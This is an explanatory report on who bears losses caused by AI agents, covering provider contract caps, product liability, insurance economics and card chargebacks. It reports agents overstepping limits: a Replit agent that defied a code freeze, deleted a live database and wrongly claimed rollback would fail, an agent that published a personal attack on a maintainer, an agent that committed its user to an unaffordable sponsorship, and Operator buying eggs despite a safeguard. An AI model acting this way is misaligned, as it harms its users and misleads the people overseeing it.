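# Intermediaries that take on liability for AI agents, and whether they oversee them

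## Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses and individuals now let agents shop, answer customers, and write and run software. Some of these agents cause losses by buying the wrong thing, deleting data or misleading a customer. One proposal is to concentrate such losses in liability-absorbing intermediaries, which are companies that take on, by agreement or by law, losses that other people cause, and that can set conditions on those people in return. Card networks and their banks already do this for card payments, and insurers do it as their main business. Proponents hope that a company with its own money at stake will monitor and restrain the agents. How much difference such a company could make depends on who would bear the loss without it,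 which at present is mostly the customer.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing was supposed to touch the live system. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data by hand.

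So the loss was small, and two parties shared it. Lemkin lost working time, and Replit had to rush out a separation between development and production databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also publicly promised to "refund him for the trouble", NDTV reported. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that this refund depended on the chief executive's goodwill. Lemkin had been posting about the experiment on social media throughout, which probably encouraged the offer.

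Goodwill would have mattered much more if the data had been lost permanently. Under Replit's commercial agreement (2026), updated in February, seven months after the incident, a customer can recover only direct damages, up to the amount the customer paid in the twelve months before an incident. The agreement excludes lost profits and business interruption. For example, if a customer who pays $100 a month needed $60,000 to rebuild a database, Replit would owe at most $1,200, and the customer would bear the other 98%. The agreement also requires customers to defend Replit if their use of the platform harms a third party. If an executive whose records were in a deleted database sued Replit, the customer could have to pay for Replit's defence.

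### The people who might pay

The user gives the agent its instructions. The deployer is the business that uses the agent for its own tasks or to serve its customers. Lemkin was both user and deployer. The agent provider, here Replit, builds or runs the agent and offers it to users; Hua and colleagues make the provider responsible for testing and securing it. Often a separate model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the agent's language model and may know little about what the agent is for.

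The injured third party may have no contract with any of them. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to write and blog, and had not read the post before the agent published it.

### Whose act is it?

An AI agent never pays for a loss itself. It owns nothing, and no legal system treats it as a person, so the law attributes its acts to the people or companies behind it. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, calls this principle "not in serious dispute" and takes the reasoning from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that an AI agent has no intentions for a court to judge, so responsibility goes to its principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts.

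The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a traveller could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot".

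The tribunal member read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

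People read too much into the Air Canada case. It is a small-claims ruling that binds no other court, Air Canada submitted almost no evidence, and nobody asked who had built the chatbot. The ruling settles whether a deployer can blame its own software when a customer complains, but the law is much less settled on whether the deployer can then recover its loss from the provider. In July 2024 a California federal court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that both the employer and Workday could be directly liable, as Li recounts. The court did not decide the claim itself. California has also passed a law, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a complete defence. As Yao notes, the law does not settle how the user and developer should divide the damage between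 them.

One of Yao's cases shows why the division is hard. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to spend that much, though a broad instruction can be read as either allowing or excluding such spending.

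Yao proposes searching the interaction log for the point where the agent left its assigned task. For an agent that strays on its own, Yao draws on the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. The injured party can still sue a human employee, but with software can sue only the company that made it. Yao therefore turns to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect whether or not it was careless.

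According to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), American jurisdictions typically class standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability, though Haykel sees signs that this may be changing.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

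This is a large change for people physically injured by software, but it does little for the losses in this section. The directive covers private individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the destruction of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and purely financial loss, so it covers neither a wiped business database nor an unwanted sponsorship deal.

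### What the contracts take back

The contract therefore decides who pays for most business losses. Hua and colleagues cite OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, which both cap liability at twelve months of fees, subject to exceptions. Both companies still have these caps. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records the same cap in the version of OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026, which it last captured in October. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* currently limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months.

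The exceptions to the cap are narrower than they sound. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, for indemnities, and for the customer's unpaid bills. Anthropic lifts it only for indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's damages and legal costs. The indemnities these two companies give their customers concern intellectual property, so they help a business whose AI output copies a protected work but not one whose agent has emptied a customer's account. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost data, so a customer in Lemkin's position might not be able to recover even the capped amount.

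Customers also indemnify AI providers. If a customer builds an application on OpenAI's models and the application harms a third party who then sues OpenAI, the customer has agreed to cover OpenAI's costs. The third party isn't bound by that contract and can still sue OpenAI, the customer or both. The contract only determines whether OpenAI or the customer ultimately pays.

The caps have some justification. A model developer sells much the same service to a student and to a hospital, and often cannot tell how much a given customer could lose. The customer can tell, and can keep backups and withhold permissions. Developers would also charge more if their liability were unlimited. But the caps depend on what the customer spends, regardless of how much damage the agent can do. A company with a multimillion-dollar AI bill could recover enough to make a claim worthwhile, while a small firm that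 gives a cheap agent access to everything it owns could recover almost nothing. Hua and colleagues add that recourse is slow and depends on human judgement, and that the customer may need logs held by the provider it is claiming against.

Responsibility is even clearer for personal agents. OpenAI sells agents called Dots that can browse, send messages and make purchases for their users. Under the Dots section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, users accept responsibility for what the agents do and for transactions made on their behalf. Users must also give suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

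Haykel recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. OpenAI's present terms would in effect send a user in that position to an intermediary, the card issuer. The outcome would then depend on rules about unauthorised payments that lawmakers wrote with thieves and lost cards in mind.

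### What makes a company an intermediary

Three features together make a company a liability-absorbing intermediary. It pays first, so the injured person gets money before anyone has settled whose fault the loss was. It controls access to something the agent needs, such as a card account, a shop's ability to take cards, or the insurance a large client demands before signing a contract. It can also see some of what the agent does, through payment records, an application form or the log of the agent's actions.

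An auditor can examine an agent closely and report frankly on it, but it cannot change how the agent works and ordinarily does not pay if the agent later destroys a client's files. A pure guarantor promises to pay but never examines the agent, like a relative who co-signs a loan without looking at the accounts. In 2025, Replit could see much of what its agent did and could change how the agent worked, but it had little obligation to pay for losses.

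An intermediary that pays for a loss at first may not bear it in the end. It can recover the money from its customers by contract, hold back some of their revenue as a reserve, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), or write exclusions so that it never owes the money. The part of the loss it still bears is its retained share. If that share is close to nothing, the company may be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it, but have little reason to do so.

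Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from insurance. The **premium** is the price of cover. The **deductible** is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Insurers use deductibles to avoid small claims and to reduce **moral hazard**, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. A deployer with full cover has less reason to keep backups, but a $25,000 deductible restores some of that incentive.

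**Adverse selection** happens before the policy begins, when the people most eager to buy cover are the ones who expect to need it. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run careful agents that lose $1,000 a year on average, and the other half run careless ones that lose $5,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone about $3,000. Many of the careful customers drop out, so the average loss among those who stay goes up, and the premium goes up too. An insurer therefore has a reason to find out which agents are careful by inspecting them, even if it has no interest in making them safer.

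A company is **judgment-proof** when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank loses the same $50,000 whether its agent does $50,000 of damage or $5 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger accident. Many agent providers are young companies that may be in this position, which is one of the better arguments for having a richer intermediary take on their liability. The argument holds only if the intermediary passes the expected cost back to the start-up, through the price it charges or the conditions it sets.

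**Subrogation** is the insurer's right, once it has paid, to take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. With AI agents this right may be worth little, because the insurer takes over the claim with any cap on liability the policyholder agreed to. If the cap were twelve months' fees, the insurer could pay out $60,000 for a deleted database and recover $1,200 from the company whose agent deleted it. Bearing most of the loss would give the insurer a motive to watch the agent, but the provider, which is best placed to repair the agent, would pay little.

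For each kind of intermediary, we need to know which company ultimately pays for a loss and which of the agent's actions that company can see and stop. It is harder to find out whether making that company pay leads to fewer losses, such as deleted databases, or only changes who pays for them.

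## When bearing a loss makes a company monitor

Long before AI agents existed, lawyers and economists asked when a company that pays for harm caused by others will also prevent it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company that wants investors' money needs an accountant to approve its accounts. If the law makes the accountant pay when the accounts turn out to be fraudulent, the accountant has a reason to check them and, if necessary, refuse approval. The accountant can do this without any power to run the client's business. Similarly, a card issuer cannot rewrite an AI agent's software, but it can decline the agent's payment.

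Kraakman notes that gatekeeper liability raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other kind of enforcement. An accountant, for example, has to spend time looking for fraud. A gatekeeper with money at stake will therefore monitor only if it expects monitoring to save more than it costs.

### The monitoring condition

Suppose that an agent has a yearly chance *p*₀ of causing a loss *L* if nobody monitors it, and a lower chance *p*₁ if an intermediary does. Monitoring costs *m* a year. The intermediary's retained share of the loss is *s*, a fraction between 0 and 1. Without monitoring, it expects to pay *s* × *p*₀ × *L*. With monitoring, it expects to pay *s* × *p*₁ × *L*, plus *m*. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile for the intermediary when

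*s*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *m*

Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and monitoring it would cost $600 and cut that chance to 1%. An intermediary that bears the whole loss would reduce its expected losses by $1,000 by monitoring, so it monitors. If it has passed half of the loss to a reinsurer, it would reduce its own expected losses by only $500, so it doesn't. It breaks even when it bears 60% of the loss. Monitoring would prevent $1,000 of expected losses in both cases, but in the second case half of the benefit would go to the reinsurer. The reinsurer could offer to share the cost, but it would then need a way to check that the intermediary was monitoring.

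The difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁ depends on what the intermediary can see and what it can stop. If it always notices the danger but notices too late half the time, monitoring only lowers the risk to 1.5%. Even an intermediary that bears the whole loss would then save only $500 by monitoring, so it would not monitor.

The size of the loss matters too. With the original probabilities, monitoring an agent that could lose at most $1,000 would save $10 a year. A company wouldn't have someone read the agent's logs by hand to save $10, but an automatic check that costs a few cents might be worth running.

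Competition can encourage intermediaries to monitor. An intermediary that bears the whole loss has expected costs of $2,000 without monitoring and $1,600 with it, so a company that monitors can undercut one that doesn't. The condition also leaves out other reasons to look at an agent, such as an insurer's wish to turn away careless customers before covering them.

### The deployer's own care

The deployer usually knows its agent better than the intermediary does and can often prevent losses more cheaply. Suppose a deployer can spend $300 a year to keep its agent away from the live database, which cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 1.5%. The precaution prevents $500 of expected losses a year, so it is worth taking. But the deployer will take it only if it saves the deployer itself more than $300 a year.

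| The deployer's position | What the precaution saves the deployer | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent, no insurance | $500 | Yes |
| Only $50,000 in assets, no insurance | $250 | No |
| Full cover for a flat fee | $0 | No |
| Cover with a $25,000 deductible, flat fee | $125 | No |
| Full cover, and the precaution earns a $400 discount | $400 | Yes |

Moral hazard is greatest when an insurer provides full cover for a flat fee, which is why competitive insurers usually offer incomplete cover (Arnott and Stiglitz 1989). But in this example a $25,000 deductible is too small to prevent this, and one large enough, above $60,000, would leave the deployer with most of the loss it wanted to insure.

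A discount works better. The deployer needs more than $300 to take the precaution, which saves an intermediary that bears the whole loss $500, so any discount between those amounts leaves both better off. If the intermediary bears only half the loss, the precaution saves it $250, so it has no reason to offer a discount large enough to change what the deployer does.

The intermediary must also be able to check that the deployer has taken the precaution. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) distinguishes between insurers that observe how much care the insured takes and insurers that don't, as does most of the later work. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) illustrates the distinction with a nuclear power plant. An insurer can easily verify that the plant has installed a safety device, and can reduce the premium if it has. But the insurer may be unable to tell how well the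 plant trains its operators, so insurance weakens the plant's incentive to train them. An AI agent's permission settings are probably more like the safety device, and how carefully employees check the agent's actions before approving them is more like the training.

### When the deployer cannot pay

A judgment-proof start-up, like the business with $50,000 in the table, skips the precaution even without insurance. Shavell showed why in a 1986 model. A business spends *x* on care, and the chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L* falls as *x* rises. The efficient level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, a risk-neutral business with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough. It may also take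 up activities that it should avoid, because it expects to pay for only part of the harm.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a business that took proper care owes nothing. If a court would treat restricting the agent's access to the database as proper care, the start-up would spend the $300 to do it, because that would remove its whole expected payment of $1,000 (2% of $50,000). This depends on courts being able to define proper care for an AI agent, which they have had few chances to do.

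A well-funded insurer or other intermediary can reduce risk more by covering the start-up than by covering a solvent deployer. If it charges the start-up for the full expected loss and takes $400 off for the precaution, the start-up takes the precaution and the risk falls below its uninsured level. For a solvent deployer that was careful before it was insured, the same discount only restores the care that insurance had removed.

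A judgment-proof business has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, if someone with assets of $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the model, risk-averse injurers buy no cover below a certain level of assets, and risk-neutral ones never buy it. So someone else, such as a large client, a card network or the legislature, has to require it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make injurers more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when they can't.

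### Blocking too much

An intermediary that bears a loss can also be too careful. Suppose a card issuer would earn a $5 fee on an agent's purchase but expects to lose $8 on it because the agent has a short track record. The purchase is worth $50 more to the user than its price. If the issuer blocks it, the issuer saves $3 and the user loses that $50 benefit. The issuer considers all of the harm it might have to pay for, but only the part of the benefit it receives as a fee.

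The user would willingly pay a $9 fee for this purchase. But an intermediary with a standard fee can't charge that, and one that can vary its fee may not know which purchases matter to the user. Reducing the issuer's share of the loss to half would also help, because the issuer would then expect to lose $4 and would let the purchase through. But in the earlier example, reducing the intermediary's share to half stopped it from monitoring. Economists have found the same conflict in bank lending.

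### When a liable lender makes accidents more likely

Some US courts read CERCLA, the 1980 law on toxic sites also known as Superfund, as making banks liable for pollution left by bankrupt borrowers. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) models a lender, a potential victim, and a firm whose owner might lack the assets to pay damages. In this model, making the lender fully liable can make accidents more frequent.

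Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, explain why making a lender liable can reduce a firm's efforts to prevent accidents. The lender cannot observe the owner's safety efforts, which depend on how much more the owner earns without an accident than after one. A serious accident bankrupts the firm, so the owner then gets nothing, whoever else is liable. A liable lender has to recover its expected clean-up costs and can collect them only from firms that stay solvent, so it demands a higher repayment when there is no accident. The owner then has less to lose from an accident and makes less effort to avoid one.

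For example, suppose an owner will earn $200,000 if there is no accident, and can reduce the chance of one from 6% to 5% by spending $1,800 in advance. The precaution raises expected earnings by $2,000, so the owner pays for it. Now suppose the law makes the lender liable for a $1 million clean-up. Even at the lower risk, the lender must add at least $50,000 to the repayment, which leaves the owner with at most $150,000 if there is no accident. The precaution now raises the owner's expected earnings by at most $1,500, so the owner skips it. Making the lender liable therefore improves a victim's chance of compensation, but also raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 6%.

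Pitchford concluded that the most efficient rule is partial lender liability or, equivalently, a requirement that owners invest a minimum amount of their own money. Boyer and Laffont also favour partial liability, but they criticise the model for taking the owner's wealth as given, since the problem disappears if the lender can choose an owner rich enough to pay for an accident. They also show that full liability works well if the lender can observe both the firm's profits and its safety efforts. Full liability leads to too little lending when the lender can't observe profits, and it doesn't make the lender reward safety efforts often enough when it can't observe them.

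Pitchford's (2001) reply to critics, *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepts that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors have bargaining power. A lender that makes more than it needs on a loan can afford to reward a borrower that avoids accidents, while one in a fiercely competitive market has no surplus to do so. Lenders can also encourage care by penalising borrowers for small accidents, such as minor spills, if these don't bankrupt the firm and they indicate how likely a large accident is. An intermediary could treat an agent's unauthorised $31 purchase of eggs in the same way, as long as small and large mistakes have the same causes.

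The best evidence, from Bellon (2021), *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, goes against Pitchford's prediction. In 1990 the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, disagreed with other American courts and ruled that a secured lender could be liable if it merely had the capacity to influence how its borrower handled hazardous waste. Congress abolished that test in 1996, so lenders in the 11th Circuit lost more of their liability than lenders elsewhere. Bellon compared what happened to industrial sites in the two groups.

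On-site pollution in the 11th Circuit rose by 13.7% relative to other sites, whereas it should have fallen if Pitchford's effect had dominated. Firms also became 17.54% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation, and they cut back on pollution-reducing process changes by 36.64%. Production didn't change, so the extra pollution did not come from making more goods. Smokestack emissions, which CERCLA did not regulate, didn't change either. The increase in pollution was greater among heavily indebted firms and those close to bankruptcy, the borrowers a bank has the most reason to watch and the most power over. Bellon concludes that liable banks had been monitoring their borrowers and that some of the banks stopped.

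This evidence comes from one legal change, and the banks had advantages that an intermediary for AI agents may lack. Their loans were secured by physical sites they could inspect, and they could refuse to renew a loan. Still, it is evidence that a liable company can reduce harm it does not directly control.

The wording of a liability rule can also discourage monitoring. In a 1985 case, *United States v. Mirabile*, the court released two lenders but not Mellon Bank, which had been more involved in supervising the polluting firm. Under that rule, a bank could protect itself by not supervising its borrowers. The 11th Circuit's test removed this protection, because a bank that could have influenced the borrower could be liable whether or not it tried to. A rule that holds an intermediary responsible for an AI agent only if the intermediary inspects it would likewise discourage inspection.

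### Insurers as regulators

The debate about whether private companies can do a regulator's job has been longest in insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers are often better than governments at collecting the information needed for good safety rules, and that in several areas they already regulate behaviour more than the government does. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators aren't paid for performance.

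*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises Ben-Shahar and Logue's reasons why an insurer would want fewer accidents, even though accidents are the reason people buy insurance. Once an insurer has fixed the premium, preventing accidents increases its profit. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers, and a customer's willingness to take precautions helps the insurer identify lower-risk customers. American car insurers, for example, were testing how well cars withstand crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

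The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. They argue that a deductible is only the absence of insurance for part of the loss, so insurers shouldn't get credit for the care it produces. The $300 precaution example largely supports them, because a deductible can't make a solvent deployer more careful than it would be without insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour, but this doesn't show that insured people are more careful than uninsured ones.

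Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that an insurer can pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a rival. Suppose an insurer spends $3,000 once to halve a deployer's 2% annual risk of a $100,000 loss. This saves the insurer $1,000 a year in expected losses, so it has to keep the deployer for more than three years to come out ahead. After one year, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer deployer a lower premium.

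A liability insurer pays when its customer is found liable, and it can make that less likely without making harm less likely. It can coach customers to tick boxes or help them keep damaging information out of court. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have done this. Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, and favours strict liability partly because it leaves less for lawyers to argue about.

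Neither side denies that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often. Trout tries to work out when it does. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and so has an interest in the answer, although the company didn't fund the research.

### Trout's two steps

An insurer has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect when its efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. If everyone were solvent, rational and well informed, and the courts worked perfectly, businesses would already take the right amount of care, and insurance could only make things worse. Trout therefore looks first for distortions that insurance could correct. These include judgment-proofness, the expectation of a government bailout, overconfidence about rare disasters, and competition that makes it unprofitable for any one firm to pay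 for safety research that its rivals can copy. The second step is to ask whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct them.

Trout expects insurers to have much less room to improve matters when the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers can leave a firm that harms them. Insurers also have less room when losses are small and frequent than when they are large and rare. This is discouraging for the ordinary losses that AI agents cause. When a coding agent deletes one customer's database, for example, the loss is small and falls on a customer, so Trout would expect insurers to help least. Trout is more hopeful about catastrophes that hit people outside the contract, and most of the article's policy proposals are about catastrophic risks at a few leading AI developers.

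This probably understates what an intermediary could do for deployers. Customers can only punish an unsafe product if they can tell that it is unsafe, and Trout accepts that firms take less care when customers can't. A deployer choosing between two new coding agents has very little evidence about which is safer. An insurer that inspected both agents and had to pay for their mistakes could give the deployer a more credible comparison than either provider could.

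For the second step, Trout considers the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into large commercial customers than into consumers and small businesses, because inspecting a customer costs money even when the policy is small. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Few deployers will buy policies that large, so most will get individual attention only if inspection is mostly automated.

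Insurers are also less effective with some kinds of risk. They need reasonably stable law and technology to know which precautions are worth paying for, and AI agents currently have neither. When a risk is new but the losses are modest, insurers tend to sell limited cover, make little effort to model the risk, and learn from claims. Catastrophic losses are too large for this approach, so insurers usually either exclude them or study them in detail. Crime is also difficult for insurers because criminals adapt and may even prefer insured victims. This is a problem for agents that outsiders can trick into making payments.

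Specialised insurers do better, and Abraham and Schwarcz agree on this. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium according to what its inspectors find. Mutual insurers also have a good record, because their policyholders own them and benefit directly from fewer accidents. The American oil spill fund, by contrast, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

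An insurer with no competitors keeps the benefits of its safety research, and studies have found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But when courts judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry, a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep the industry's standards low. Intense competition can lead insurers to underprice the risk and spend too little on prevention.

The evidence Trout collects fits this picture fairly well. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to increase pollution and at best reduces it slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce harm. In a study of American car insurance, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and then became 30% safer. This is encouraging for monitoring AI agents, which can record their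 own actions at least as easily as a car can. But these drivers had volunteered, and others might have responded less to monitoring.

### Who can see the agent

This kind of monitoring may become more valuable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result is falling much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They conclude that the profits will go to whoever can verify the work and guarantee it. They expect companies to compete on their ability to "price, insure, and warrant autonomous outcomes", a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

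If this is right, the companies that observe agents best should bear the agents' risk, or at least set its price. A company that can distinguish safe agents from dangerous ones can offer better terms for the safe ones, which leaves the dangerous ones to competitors that can't tell the difference. The monitoring condition supports the same conclusion, since a company that already has an agent's records can check them more cheaply.

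But a company isn't obliged to pay for an agent's mistakes just because it can observe the agent. A provider like Replit will give up its cap on liability only if customers demand it, or if it can charge enough extra to cover the risk. It could also sell its data to an insurer, or keep the data and leave the insurer to price the agent's risk with incomplete information.

Catalini and colleagues also expect businesses to deploy agents that nobody has properly verified, because each business keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They warn against using AI to check AI, since both systems may miss the same errors. An intermediary that relied on such a check would think it had cut the risk from 2% to 1% when it had perhaps cut it only to 1.8%. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how large these effects are.

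### What to check in each arrangement

Whether an intermediary that bears losses will monitor AI agents depends mainly on how much of the loss it keeps, what it can see the agents doing, what it can stop them from doing, and whether it charges less to customers who take more care.

The most important fact about the retained share is who would pay for the next dollar of loss. An insurer whose policy pays up to $1 million has a strong financial reason to prevent a $900,000 loss, but none to stop a $1 million loss from growing to $5 million. A card network's fee income and an insurer's total claims, however large, are weak evidence of who would pay for that next dollar.

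An intermediary should be able to see an agent's actions in time to prevent harm. If it reads the record only after a claim, it can work out who should pay and may set a better price next year, but it is too late to prevent the loss, such as a deleted database. It should also have a reasonably precise way to stop the agent. If its only option is to close the deployer's account, it will either hesitate too long or block a lot of useful activity along with the harmful action.

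A price that rises with a deployer's revenue or depends on its industry gives the deployer no more reason to take care than a flat fee does. The useful test is whether a deployer that restricted its agent's access would save enough on the price to cover the cost of doing so.

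## Chargebacks and how card networks police merchants

Card companies were paying for losses caused by others decades before AI agents could shop, and they have built a detailed system for monitoring merchants to limit those losses. The system centres on the **chargeback**, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. Networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry the payments and write the rules. The money passes between two banks: the **issuer**, which gave the cardholder the card, and the **acquirer**, which handles card payments for the merchant.

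### A disputed $200 payment

Suppose someone pays an online shop $200 by credit card for headphones that never arrive. *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016) describes how the loss can pass from one party to another several times.

| Step | What happens | Who is now short $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The issuer pays the acquirer, and the merchant gets the money within a few days | The cardholder |
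| Claim | The cardholder disputes the payment and need not pay while the issuer investigates | The issuer |
| Chargeback | The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer through the network | The acquirer |
| Debit | The acquirer takes the money from the merchant's account | The merchant |
| Evidence | The merchant sends proof of delivery and, if it is good enough, gets the money back | The issuer, unless it can bill the cardholder again |
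| Arbitration | The issuer and merchant still disagree, so the network decides | Whoever loses |

The debit fails if the merchant has gone bankrupt or disappeared. The acquirer then bears the loss, because it has already returned $200 to the issuer.

Filing a claim doesn't always put money in the cardholder's account. A credit card issuer may add a temporary credit, but US law only requires it to let the cardholder withhold payment. With a debit card, the money has already left the account, so a bank that needs more than ten business days to investigate generally has to give a provisional credit. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, but it must tell the cardholder in writing within three business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

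Merchants usually pay for chargebacks. Hayashi and colleagues collected data for the year to September 2014 from companies that processed more than 20% of American card purchases made without a PIN. On Visa and Mastercard payments, merchants bore about 80% of chargebacks by number and 70% by value, and issuers bore the rest. The average chargeback was $222, while the average sale was $56. Merchants seem to leave many small chargebacks uncontested, since gathering evidence can cost more than the payment is worth.

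Remote payments, most of them online, were about 50 times as likely to end in a chargeback as payments in person, but only about 29 in every 10,000 remote payments did.

A chargeback can return no more than the cardholder paid, so a customer whose coding agent deleted a database could get back only the subscription fee.

### What the law requires and what the networks add

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gives American credit card holders the right to dispute a charge. Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the cardholder must complain in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Meanwhile, it may not try to collect the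 disputed amount, report the cardholder as delinquent for withholding it, or close the account because the cardholder complained in good faith.

These rules cover payments the cardholder did not authorise, goods that never arrived, and goods the cardholder refused because they were not as agreed. They don't cover the quality of goods the cardholder accepted, though a separate part of Regulation Z gives some protection in those cases.

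The law governs how the issuer treats the cardholder, but recovering the $200 from a merchant is a matter for the networks' private rules. Douglass, in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems*, calls the combination a "tangled web". Their timelines do not always match. Some chargebacks take more than a year to resolve, but an issuer that has credited the cardholder cannot reverse the credit once the legal deadline has passed, even if new evidence shows that the headphones arrived. An issuer that loses a late arbitration may therefore have to pay the $200 itself.

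Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes laws like this one as conscripting large companies to protect consumers from other companies. But Congress conscripted only the issuers. Acquirers supervise merchants because the networks' contracts require it and because the acquirers' own money is at risk.

### Why acquirers watch merchants

Visa's rules make an acquirer responsible for overseeing its merchants and for any losses they incur (Visa, 2024). How much an acquirer could lose depends on what the merchant sells. A shop that hands over goods at the till creates little risk. A travel company that sells $50,000 of holidays a month, six months ahead, owes its customers about $300,000 of holidays at any time. If it fails, nearly all of those customers can dispute their payments.

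An acquirer can protect itself with a **rolling reserve**, a share of the merchant's revenue that it holds back temporarily. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) report in *Priceless* that acquirers commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. At 10% for 180 days, the travel company's reserve would grow to about $30,000. That would cover 150 chargebacks of $200 but leave the acquirer exposed to the other $270,000, so the acquirer also needs to know whether the company is likely to survive until summer.

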